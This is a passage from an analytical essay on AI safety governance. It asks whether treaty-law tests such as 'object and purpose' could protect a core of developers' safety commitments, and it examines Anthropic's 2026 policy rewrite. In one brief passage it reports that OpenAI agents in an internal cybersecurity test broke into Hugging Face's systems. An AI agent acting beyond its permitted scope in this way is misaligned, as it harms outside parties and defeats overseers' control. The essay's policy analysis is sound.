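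A reviewer with the general standard should catch this, though doing so takes trial data more than legal skill. A change from doubling to tripling, which would move the threshold from 24 to 36 percent, would be harder to judge. It could be a sensible statistical correction or a quiet loosening. The company could not predict how the reviewer would rule, and a cautious reviewer might block a harmless change.

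The list does best on the third revision, which plainly contradicts its second line. Under the general standard, the company could argue, much as Anthropic did in 2026, that a careful developer who holds back leaves the field to less careful ones. A reviewer persuaded that the exception itself therefore protects against catastrophic harm would uphold it. But the list would also forbid a much more reasonable exception. Suppose a rival has published an equally dangerous model that anyone can download, so one of the company's safeguards no longer keeps dangerous information from anybody. The second line would still require the safeguard.

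A drafter could keep the list and add the Turkish rule against indirect change, with a stricter test of effect than the Turkish Court applied. The reviewer would have to describe a model that the old text would have held back and the new text would let through without the same safeguards. The tenfold definition fails this test because the model with the 90 percent success rate is such a model. The tripling also fails, for any model that falls between 24 and 36 percent, so the company would need some way to defend a good correction. Following Austria's approach, the reviewer could send the revision to a slower procedure with wider consent instead of voiding it. The same procedure could apply to deleting a threshold that the list omits.

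Small changes could still add up, as they did in Austria. A company might raise a threshold from doubling to tripling one year and to fourfold the next, each time with a plausible reason. To catch this, the reviewer could compare every revision with the original framework, not just the previous version. That comparison is easier for a short policy with numerical thresholds than for a constitution. But a company that had learned its first threshold was wrong would have to justify changing it all over again at every later revision.

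## Can the treaty test of "object and purpose" identify a revision that defeats a policy?

In several situations, the law of treaties forbids a state from defeating a treaty's "object and purpose", roughly its essential aims. A reviewer applying this test to a revised safety framework would ask whether the framework could still achieve its aims. In this respect the test suits a safety framework better than Colombia's substitution test, under which judges ask whether an amendment has replaced the constitution with a different one. A company could ruin its safety framework while leaving it recognisably the same document.

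### Where the test appears

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the general rules on how states make, change and end treaties. It does not define "object and purpose", but the phrase sets a limit in five important articles:

- Article 18: a state that has signed a treaty but is not yet bound by it must not act in ways that would defeat its object and purpose, unless the state has made clear that it will not join.
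- Article 19(c): a state may join a treaty with a reservation, which is a unilateral statement that excludes or changes the effect of some provisions for that state. It may not do so if the reservation is incompatible with the object and purpose.
- Article 41: some of the parties may modify a treaty among themselves, but not if this harms the other parties' rights or departs from a provision that the object and purpose depend on.
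- Article 58: a similar limit applies when some of the parties agree to suspend provisions among themselves.
- Article 60: violating a provision that is essential to the object or purpose is a "material breach", which can entitle other parties to suspend or end the treaty.

Reservations are the closest match to a company's revision, because the author of a reservation loosens its own obligations by its own decision.

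### From the Genocide Convention to the 2011 Guide

By the end of 1950, eight states had made eighteen reservations to the Genocide Convention of 1948. All eight had reservations to Article IX, which lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. The Convention had no clause on reservations. The UN Secretary-General, who kept the record of ratifications, followed an older practice under which a reservation needed the consent of every other party, so a single objection could keep a state out. The General Assembly asked the Court for advice.

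The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951) rejected the unanimity rule by seven votes to five. The majority reasoned that the drafters wanted as many states as possible to join, so they could not have meant to exclude a state over a minor reservation. The majority also reasoned that the drafters would not have sacrificed the Convention's aims to gain members. A state with a disputed reservation could therefore be a party if the reservation was compatible with the Convention's object and purpose, and otherwise could not.

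Four of the five dissenters asked in a joint opinion what the object and purpose was: "To repress genocide? Of course; but is it more than that?" They wanted to know whether it included the enforcement articles, since those were the ones states were refusing to accept. The majority had not answered this. Kritsiotis recounts in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose* that the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, also criticised the test in 1951. The Commission thought any division of a treaty's provisions into essential and inessential ones would be subjective. States nevertheless wrote the test into the Vienna Convention in 1969.

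In 1993 the Commission began trying to clarify the rules, which took it 18 years. Its special rapporteur, the French lawyer Alain Pellet, first tried to define the object and purpose itself. Pellet recalls in *Note on draft guideline 3.1.5* (2006) that his draft equated it with the "essential provisions of the treaty, which constitute its raison d'être". The Commission's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011) instead defines the damage a reservation must do to be incompatible with the object and purpose. The reservation must affect an essential element that is necessary to the treaty's "general tenour", in a way that "impairs the raison d'être of the treaty". A reservation that affects an essential element can therefore still be allowed if it does little harm.

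An interpreter determines a treaty's object and purpose by reading its terms in good faith and in context, especially its title and preamble. The interpreter may also consult the drafting history, the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty and, where appropriate, the parties' later practice.

An incompatible reservation is void, whether other states object to it or accept it. In its draft commentary, the International Law Commission explained that acceptance would in effect modify the treaty between two parties in a way that Article 41 forbids. The state that made the reservation normally remains a party without the benefit of the reservation, but it may announce at any time that it does not want to be bound on those terms. A reviewer of safety frameworks could not offer a company that choice, because a company that lost a ruling could then abandon the whole framework.

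The Guide is not a treaty, so it does not bind states, although courts and governments can use it as evidence of the law.

### Who decides?

The 1951 majority left each state to judge reservations "individually and from its own standpoint", so one party can treat a reservation as valid while another treats it as void. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that does not object to a reservation within twelve months normally counts as having accepted it. States seldom object to reservations to human rights treaties, perhaps because they gain little from a quarrel over how another government treats its own citizens. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination settles the question collectively, by treating a reservation as incompatible if two-thirds of the parties object to it.

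Some international bodies have decided for themselves whether a reservation is valid instead of leaving that to states. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), a police board in Lausanne had fined Marlène Belilos for joining an unauthorised demonstration, and she complained that no independent court had been able to hear her case in full. Switzerland relied on an "interpretative declaration" it had made when it joined the European Convention on Human Rights. No other state had objected to the declaration. The European Court of Human Rights held that it was really a reservation, that it was invalid, and that Switzerland remained bound by the Convention without it. The court relied on the Convention's ban on reservations "of a general character", not on the Convention's object and purpose.

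The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, went further in its General Comment 24 of 1994. It concluded, in a passage Kritsiotis quotes, that it "necessarily falls to the Committee" to decide whether a reservation is compatible with the Covenant. The Committee argued that states were poorly placed to judge this for human rights treaties, which protect individuals and are not simply exchanges of promises between governments. It also defined the object and purpose broadly. A state could not reserve a right to provide no remedies for violations, refuse to report to the Committee, or reject its interpretations. If a reservation was invalid, the state would normally remain bound by the provision it had tried to avoid.

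The United States, Britain and France objected, arguing that the Committee could not give binding rulings or hold a state to obligations the state had refused to accept.

The Guide takes a middle position. A court's assessment of a reservation binds the parties to a dispute if the court has the power to bind them. A monitoring body may also assess reservations, but its assessment has no more legal effect than the document that contains it. The state only has to consider it. The Commission advises states to specify these powers when they create such a body. A company that wanted its reviewer to void revisions would likewise have to grant that power expressly, because a power to monitor the framework would not imply it.

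### How vague is the phrase?

The international lawyer Jan Klabbers argues in *How to Defeat a Treaty's Object and Purpose Pending Entry into Force* that the duty in Article 18 works well for treaties that resemble contracts but poorly for treaties that set general standards. Lawyers have tested for violations by asking what the offending state intended or what the other states could legitimately expect. Klabbers finds these tests inadequate and proposes looking for "manifest intent", which he considers relatively objective and better suited to standard-setting treaties.

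A safety framework is closer to a treaty that sets standards. But a test that looks for manifest intent would mostly catch cynical revisions. If directors sincerely believed that loosening a safeguard was the responsible choice, their revision would probably pass, even if it made a catastrophe much more likely.

Other scholars have complained about the phrase for decades. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who drafted much of what became the Vienna Convention, called the principle "essentially subjective" in 1962. Martti Koskenniemi objected that the International Court of Justice had never explained how to apply it. Jonas and Saunders's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty* recommends interpreting a treaty by moving back and forth between its individual provisions and the logic of the whole. Two careful readers could follow this sensible advice and still disagree. Pellet has suggested that the ambiguity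 allowed states to adopt the system and may explain its relative success. A company might likewise accept a vague test because it expects to win the argument later.

The dispute over Article IX of the Genocide Convention shows how long such disagreements can last. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda, partly under that article, although Rwanda had made a reservation to it. Congo argued that the Convention's purpose was to end impunity for genocide and that the reservation let Rwanda escape scrutiny. Rwanda answered that it had rejected only a procedure and none of its duties, and that fourteen other states had similar reservations.

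In 2006 the Court agreed with Rwanda. Five judges accepted the result but wrote that the answer was not self-evident and that the Court should return to the question. In 2025 the Court dismissed Sudan's genocide case against the United Arab Emirates because of the same kind of reservation. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* still treats Article IX's place in the Convention's purpose as a complex issue.

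### All the parties together may do what one may not

The object-and-purpose test does not limit what the parties to a treaty can do when they all agree. Under the Vienna Convention, they may amend the treaty by agreement, and may end it at any time if they all consent. The parties to a treaty that bans whaling, for instance, could agree to replace the ban with hunting quotas. The main limit is that no treaty may conflict with a "peremptory norm", a rule, such as the ban on genocide, from which international law permits no departure.

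The treaty test mainly protects each party from the others. Germany's eternity clause and India's basic structure doctrine instead bind the whole amending body, even when it is unanimous.

A company is the only party to its safety framework. It writes the framework and makes the promises in it, so it may change the framework as it likes, just as all the parties to a treaty may change the treaty if they agree. A company could copy the Guide's definition word for word into its framework and still be free to drop it.

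A policy could have other parties if several developers signed a common framework. The test would then restrain a developer that revised the framework on its own, and a rule like Article 41 would restrain two developers that made a side agreement. The test would fail if all the developers wanted to loosen the framework, which is quite likely because they compete and face similar pressures.

A common framework would also need a rule for what happens when one developer breaks it, and treaty law offers two models. Under Article 60, if a material breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may suspend its own performance. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, since a state that keeps disarming while its rival rearms puts itself in danger. But states may not use a breach to suspend provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so one army's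 mistreatment of prisoners does not release the other army from its duties.

A safety framework could contain promises of both kinds. A promise to slow the development of AI that improves itself resembles disarmament, because one developer may achieve little by slowing down alone. A promise not to release a model that helps people make biological weapons is closer to the humanitarian rule. A rival's dangerous model does not make a second one harmless, although the second may add less risk if the first is already freely available. Developers who wrote a single exception for competitors' conduct would treat the two promises alike.

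Article 37(2) suggests another way to supply a counterparty. A treaty can give a right to a state that is not a party to it, and if the parties intended that right to be irrevocable, they need that state's consent to revoke it. A company could similarly give an outside organisation the right to insist on the protected core, so that the company would need the organisation's consent to change it. This leaves open whether domestic law would enforce such a right.

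### The test as steps for a safety framework

With such an arrangement in place, a reviewer could apply most of the Guide's method directly. Suppose a framework's stated aim is that none of the company's models will cause a catastrophe. The company promises to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release, to add safeguards where the tests show danger, to publish a report every three months, and to let an outside body inspect the tests. The reviewer would then proceed as follows:

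1. Find the purpose. The reviewer reads the title, the stated aims and the commitments together, and uses what the company published when it adopted the framework to resolve doubts. It should not rely on the company's later practice. In a treaty, later practice can show what several parties came to agree on, but a company could shrink its own purpose simply by neglecting it.
2. Find the provisions that the framework cannot do without. The reviewer imagines removing each one and asks whether the rest could still achieve the purpose. The Guide requires attention to how provisions depend on one another, which matters here because testing without safeguards would protect nobody.
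3. Establish what the revision does, whatever the company calls it. Switzerland's "interpretative declaration" was in substance a reservation, and a company's "clarification" can likewise remove a duty. The Guide also requires reservations to be clear enough for others to assess, so the reviewer should reject a revision whose effect it cannot determine.
4. Decide whether the revision impairs the purpose by damaging an essential provision. The reviewer considers which models the company could release under the new text and what protection they would have.
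5. If it does, declare the revision void. Approval by the company's investors or customers would not save it.

A change from quarterly to half-yearly reports would probably stand, because the framework could achieve its aim with either. Replacing testing before release with monitoring afterwards would damage an essential provision. The damage is clearest for a model that anyone can download, because the company could not take it back after discovering a danger. If the model ran only on the company's own servers, the company could withdraw it and would have a better argument for the change, though still a weak one if serious harm could happen within days.

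Article 18 is also a precedent for delaying a revision until the reviewer has ruled, because it forbids a state from undermining a treaty it has signed but is not yet bound by.

### Where honest reviewers would still disagree

Two reviewers could follow these steps and state the purpose at different levels. One might say that the framework exists to stop this company's models from causing a catastrophe, and the other that it exists to reduce the danger from AI in general. Anthropic's 2026 argument about careful developers falling behind would count only under the broader purpose. The 1951 majority faced a similar difficulty because it gave the Genocide Convention two purposes, protecting human groups and attracting the widest possible membership. A drafter can reduce this problem by stating one main purpose and ranking any others below it.

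They might also disagree about whether outside inspection is essential. A reviewer who followed the International Court of Justice could hold that a company that ends inspection still has all its substantive duties, while one who followed the Human Rights Committee could hold that inspection helps make those duties effective. The Guide doesn't fully support either view. It lets a state reserve against a monitoring clause unless the clause is essential to the treaty's reason for existing or the treaty's very purpose is to set up the monitoring. The Committee's approach seems better suited to a company, because outsiders usually have no other way to learn what its tests found. A framework could settle the matter by listing inspection among its protected commitments.

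Finally, they could agree on the purpose and the essential provisions but disagree on how much damage is too much. The Guide uses "impairs" for reservations, while Article 18 forbids only acts that would "defeat" a treaty's object and purpose. Suppose a revision doubled the yearly risk of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in five hundred. That would impair the purpose, but a reviewer could reasonably deny that it defeated it. Estimates of such risks are also rough, so one reviewer might see a doubling where another saw no change. A cautious reviewer applying "impairs" could block many reasonable corrections. Under "defeats", a reviewer could void only the most extreme revisions, which a company that wanted to weaken its framework would have little reason to propose.

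## Which safety commitments could form the core?

Reviewers will disagree less about which commitments are essential if a drafter has already named them. The list should be short, because the company cannot easily correct a mistake once the mistake is protected. A drafter could ask four questions about each candidate:

1. Does the framework fail its purpose without this commitment?
2. Will the commitment still be right as knowledge changes?
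3. Can an outsider check whether the company keeps it?
4. Can the company keep it whatever other developers do?

Limiting the core to necessary commitments keeps the list short. In 1967 India's Supreme Court barred Parliament from curtailing any fundamental right, including property, but it abandoned that position six years later. Choosing commitments that will last guards against Portugal's mistake of entrenching the economic program of one revolutionary year. Checking compliance matters because a company could leave a protected promise in the text and quietly ignore it.

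The question about other developers has no real counterpart in constitutional law. A country's bill of rights does not become harmful when its neighbours lack one, but a company's promise to pause might if other developers don't make the same promise. A company that thinks its promise is making the world less safe has a respectable reason to break it, and the reviewer will come under pressure to interpret it away. Companies could abuse this question by declaring every expensive promise impossible to keep alone, so cost by itself should not count. The test should be whether keeping the promise alone would defeat the framework's own purpose, as Anthropic argues a lone pause would.

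Durable promises tend to be hard to check. A demand for "adequate safeguards" will still be right in ten years, but nobody can check compliance without knowing what counts as adequate. A rule that filters must block 95 percent of dangerous requests is easy to check but may be wrong by next year. A drafter can make a commitment somewhat durable and somewhat easy to check by protecting the duty and letting the company set the numbers, provided that the company publishes them before it tests the model they apply to.

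### What developers have kept and dropped

Specific numbers and test methods have become outdated fastest. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for tests with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because its techniques could not predict capabilities so precisely. Some of its tests also omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The second version, in October 2024, replaced the margin with informal estimates. It also replaced the fixed set of tests with a duty to make the case that a model is far enough from each threshold, since the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. If a protected core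 had included the 2023 methods, it would have required measurements that Anthropic could not make.

Developers have also changed their minds about which abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the abilities it first described did not need the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing and faster preparation. In 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication from the risks it tracks to a list of research topics, because it thought its account of the threat was immature. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had a level for models that could rent hardware and run copies of themselves, and the company dropped it from the next version in February 2025.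 Agreement among three developers is some evidence that the threshold was premature. But all three had an interest in thinking so, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

Developers went in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI dropped it from its list of risks in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Freezing either company's list would have locked in a choice that the other considered wrong.

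OpenAI also rewrote its rule on release. The beta version of December 2023 barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" risk after OpenAI added safeguards. The 2025 version abolished the scores because OpenAI had come to think that rerunning capability tests on a model with its safeguards attached was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This is a better question, but the answer is much harder to check. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure, but objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

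One promise that Anthropic dropped seems more worth protecting than any of these. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and it had promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, arguing that thresholds do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It first applied its third level of safeguards to a model in May 2025, so it would probably have had to keep the original promise within weeks. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but this was one of the few promises that made the company set a standard before it knew how its models would score.

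Developers' broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to publish safety frameworks by the next summit in February 2025, and to explain how outsiders take part. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

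The Seoul commitments have had mixed results. About eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's list of twelve developers with frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and the company replied that it was keeping them. Anthropic (2026) still lists the Seoul text on its Transparency Hub among the commitments it is "meeting and working towards", although its own policy no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop. Nobody has had to amend the Seoul text, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change what the promise requires by editing its own framework.

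### Testing the candidates

The table applies the four questions to seven commitments that most frameworks contain in some form.

| Commitment | Necessary? | Stays right? | Outsider can check? | Company can keep it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Yes | Yes, if the standard can change | Only against a standard published in advance | Deployment mostly, training disputed |
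| Risk assessment before deployment | Yes | Yes, if it also covers internal use | Mostly, from published reports | Yes |
| Publishing the framework and every change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent review | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, if qualified reviewers exist |
| Protected reporting by staff | Not by itself | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Security of model weights | Yes, unless the weights are public | The aim does, the controls do not | Only through auditors | Up to a point |
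| The rule on changing the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule on changing the framework belongs in the core whatever else is included, because a company that can rewrite that rule can then change every other commitment. The commitment to publish also clearly belongs there, though it should require the company to publish changes before they take effect. These two rules achieve little alone, since a company could still abandon every safeguard after announcing the change in full and on time.

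A drafter in 2023 would probably have required risk assessment "before deployment", but that wording is already too narrow because AI systems can do damage during internal testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The core should therefore require an assessment before any internal or external use that could do serious harm, and leave methods and intervals open.

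Developers have promised independent review only in hedged terms. OpenAI offers outside testing of capabilities when it is "available and feasible", and promises in its legal framework only that it "may" consult outside experts. Anthropic must obtain outside review of a Risk Report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the company's conclusions. The hedging is hard to justify on competitive grounds, because no rival can stop a company from inviting a reviewer. A better excuse is that Anthropic found no well-established organisations that do this work. A core commitment could require at least one reviewer with full access, no financial interest in the company and freedom to publish, and leave the choice of reviewer and the timetable to ordinary rules.

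Protected reporting by staff could belong in the core because outside reviewers and auditors depend on what the company shows them, and employees can reveal what it has left out. A framework could in principle work without it if every other check worked. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice. A month later, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked companies to end such agreements, accept anonymous reports and not punish staff who go public when other channels fail.

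Anthropic now promises that its agreements will not stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, and that a board member will be among those who receive complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026, it published a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. In July, it narrowed the group that must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth, which are reasonable grounds, and other staff still get lightly redacted versions. But because employees can only report what they know, a core that protected the reporting channel and not access to information could easily be circumvented by restricting that access.

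Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards, so theft would undo every promise about release. A commitment to prevent theft is empty for a developer that publishes its weights, and everything then depends on the decision to publish. Views on the right level of protection keep changing. In 2024 Anthropic removed from its lower security standard a duty to guard against distillation, in which outsiders train a copy on a model's answers, and in 2025 it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its higher standard covers.

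For models that could replace scarce experts in making novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. It promises to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now. That promise suggests a suitable core rule, under which the company may change its controls but may not reduce the overall protection of a model with the same abilities. Auditors would have to check this in private, because publishing the controls would help people steal the model.

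### The duty to stop

A company that kept six of the seven commitments but not the duty to stop could still do great harm. It could assess a model, let a reviewer confirm that it was dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway. Yet developers say they cannot keep the duty to stop unless their competitors do too. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might not follow its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause on adjusting to competitors two months later, and in 2026 Anthropic made its commitments to delay depend on competitors' conduct.

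OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence of how far one company can go in stopping its own work. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

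OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes "great cost and delays" to the company's research and estimates that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI then released the model broadly, with strengthened protections.

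OpenAI, a leading developer, interrupted some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. This weakens the claim that no company can stop alone, but only for stops that last weeks. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It continued smaller training runs in August, which looks more like slowing than halting, though it could argue that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the Critical level.

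The framework does little to settle this, because its detailed examples of safeguards cover only the lower "High" level. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, it was still promising that update. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connected the update to Astra nearing the Critical threshold. When testers tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, against 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI adds other safeguards on top of refusals, but its framework sets no figure that would let an outsider judge whether 91.5 percent is enough.

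A core could deal with this by requiring the company to publish the standard for each level of danger before it trains a model likely to reach that level. A developer can keep this promise whatever its rivals do, since writing a standard takes far less time than meeting one. The rule would also restore, in a more flexible form, the promise that Anthropic withdrew in March 2025.

The core could then treat deployment more strictly than training. A company that withholds a model can continue its research and sell its other products, and it can also withhold only the model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. In its legal framework, OpenAI already commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. This rule makes no exception for what rivals do, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.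 An unconditional ban on deployment without adequate safeguards therefore seems possible for most models. The hardest case is still when anyone can already download an equally dangerous model from a rival.

Training is harder to cover, because nobody knows how long a missing safeguard will take to build. If it takes years, a company that waits will probably lose its lead to one that does not. Yet the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, so a core that covered only deployment would miss a growing part of the danger. One compromise is to halt training past a threshold without the required safeguards for a limited time, say 60 days or until the reviewer had reported, whichever came later. After that, the company could continue only under an exception written into the core. Because the exception already allows for what rivals do, the company could keep this commitment in any competitive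 situation.

The strength of the duty would then depend on how the exception is worded, especially when the facts are unclear. Under OpenAI's clause on adjusting to competitors, the duty stands unless the company has confirmed a rival's release. Anthropic's duty to delay, by contrast, begins only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that its competitors are well protected. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. Companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models, so the facts will usually be unclear, and a core should follow OpenAI in making the company prove that the exception applies.

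OpenAI's clause sets a low bar when a rival is careless. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could stay more protective by stopping 51 percent. The clause's limit on overall risk should prevent such a large cut in safeguards. But several developers could adjust one after another, each staying within that limit while adding a little risk to a total the others had already raised. A protected exception should therefore expire after a few months unless the reviewer renews it, and the reviewer should compare the company's safeguards with those it had before the first adjustment.

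### Proposals from developers and researchers

Nobody seems to have published a list of commitments that a developer should make unamendable, but some proposals come close. In its 2023 proposal for safety frameworks, METR asked each developer to state its limits, protections, tests, planned responses and means of accountability, and to avoid changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way. Anthropic separates the plans it expects to fulfil "regardless of what any other company does" from its recommendations for the whole industry. This division in effect shows which commitments the company thinks it can keep alone, and the full duty to stop is among the industry recommendations.

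OpenAI has moved towards a shared rule. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting to support collective action. On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and that "every frontier lab should be willing" to commit to the same. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), adds that OpenAI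 thinks a developer that holds back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

A shared rule would remove the main objection to a protected duty to stop, because no signatory would be holding back alone. But the rule would need common thresholds. In Seoul, twenty companies signed a promise to stop, and each company decides for itself when the promise applies.

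## Would a reviewer have voided Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop without waiting for other developers to do the same. A reviewer with the power to void revisions would probably have struck down that withdrawal and let the rest of the rewrite stand. The case is closer than it looks, though, because the old policy already contained an exception for careless rivals.

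### The two texts

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which replaced it on February 24. ASL-3 and ASL-4 are the third and fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 security protects a model against most thieves without a state's resources, and ASL-4 security would have to protect it against states.

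| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Any model capable of catastrophic harm | No training or deployment until safeguards keep the risk acceptable | The industry should make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but Anthropic does not commit to this alone |
| Models that help novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Models that greatly speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case that the risk is acceptable | Security research projects, closer monitoring of internal work, and Risk Reports with outside review |
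| Safeguards are not ready | Interim measures or, failing those, withdrawing the model, deleting its weights or pausing training | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close competitors are all well protected |

Anthropic had written the procedure in the last row only for ASL-3, and it never defined ASL-4. But it had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold, so it was not free to go ahead just because the definition was missing.

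Version 3.0 also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists security and safeguards goals that Anthropic grades publicly but calls "not hard commitments". Risk Reports cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk, and version 2.2 had no regular report of that kind.

Anthropic justified the change by citing the collective action problem that a careful developer faces if it pauses alone. It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

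The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to crossing. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. There is an innocent explanation, since ASL-3 security was already in place and Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Still, a reviewer should look harder at a revision that removes a duty just before it applies.

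### The exception for careless rivals

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the exception back to the policy's first version. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened the exception to cover any careless rival.

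By version 2.2, the exception was a footnote to the clause on changing the policy. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The other developer's conduct had to pose a serious risk to the world, to which Anthropic's own models would add little. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

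Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's old commitments were conditional in principle. In 2026, however, Anthropic described them as stricter than that, saying it had made them "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is usually the case.

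### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He mainly defends the rewrite by arguing that a company cannot foresee well enough what it should bind itself to do. He also thought the old thresholds distorted the company's judgment. Crossing one could mean enormous costs or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. He saw no way to protect models against the best-resourced states in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years, and thought that pausing unilaterally would be a mistake. He had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change a great deal, and wished it had looked less like unilateral promises.

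Critics answer that Anthropic's staff had presented it as exactly that. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, as writing that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were and never claimed that they would not move. This is true of the text, since Anthropic always kept the power to revise it. But someone deciding whether to take a job there is unlikely to have understood him that way, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression.

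Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the promise for its own sake. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company to account for breaking its word. thezvi agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. This complicates the case for a reviewer, who would have been enforcing a promise that some of Anthropic's sharpest critics thought it should never have made.

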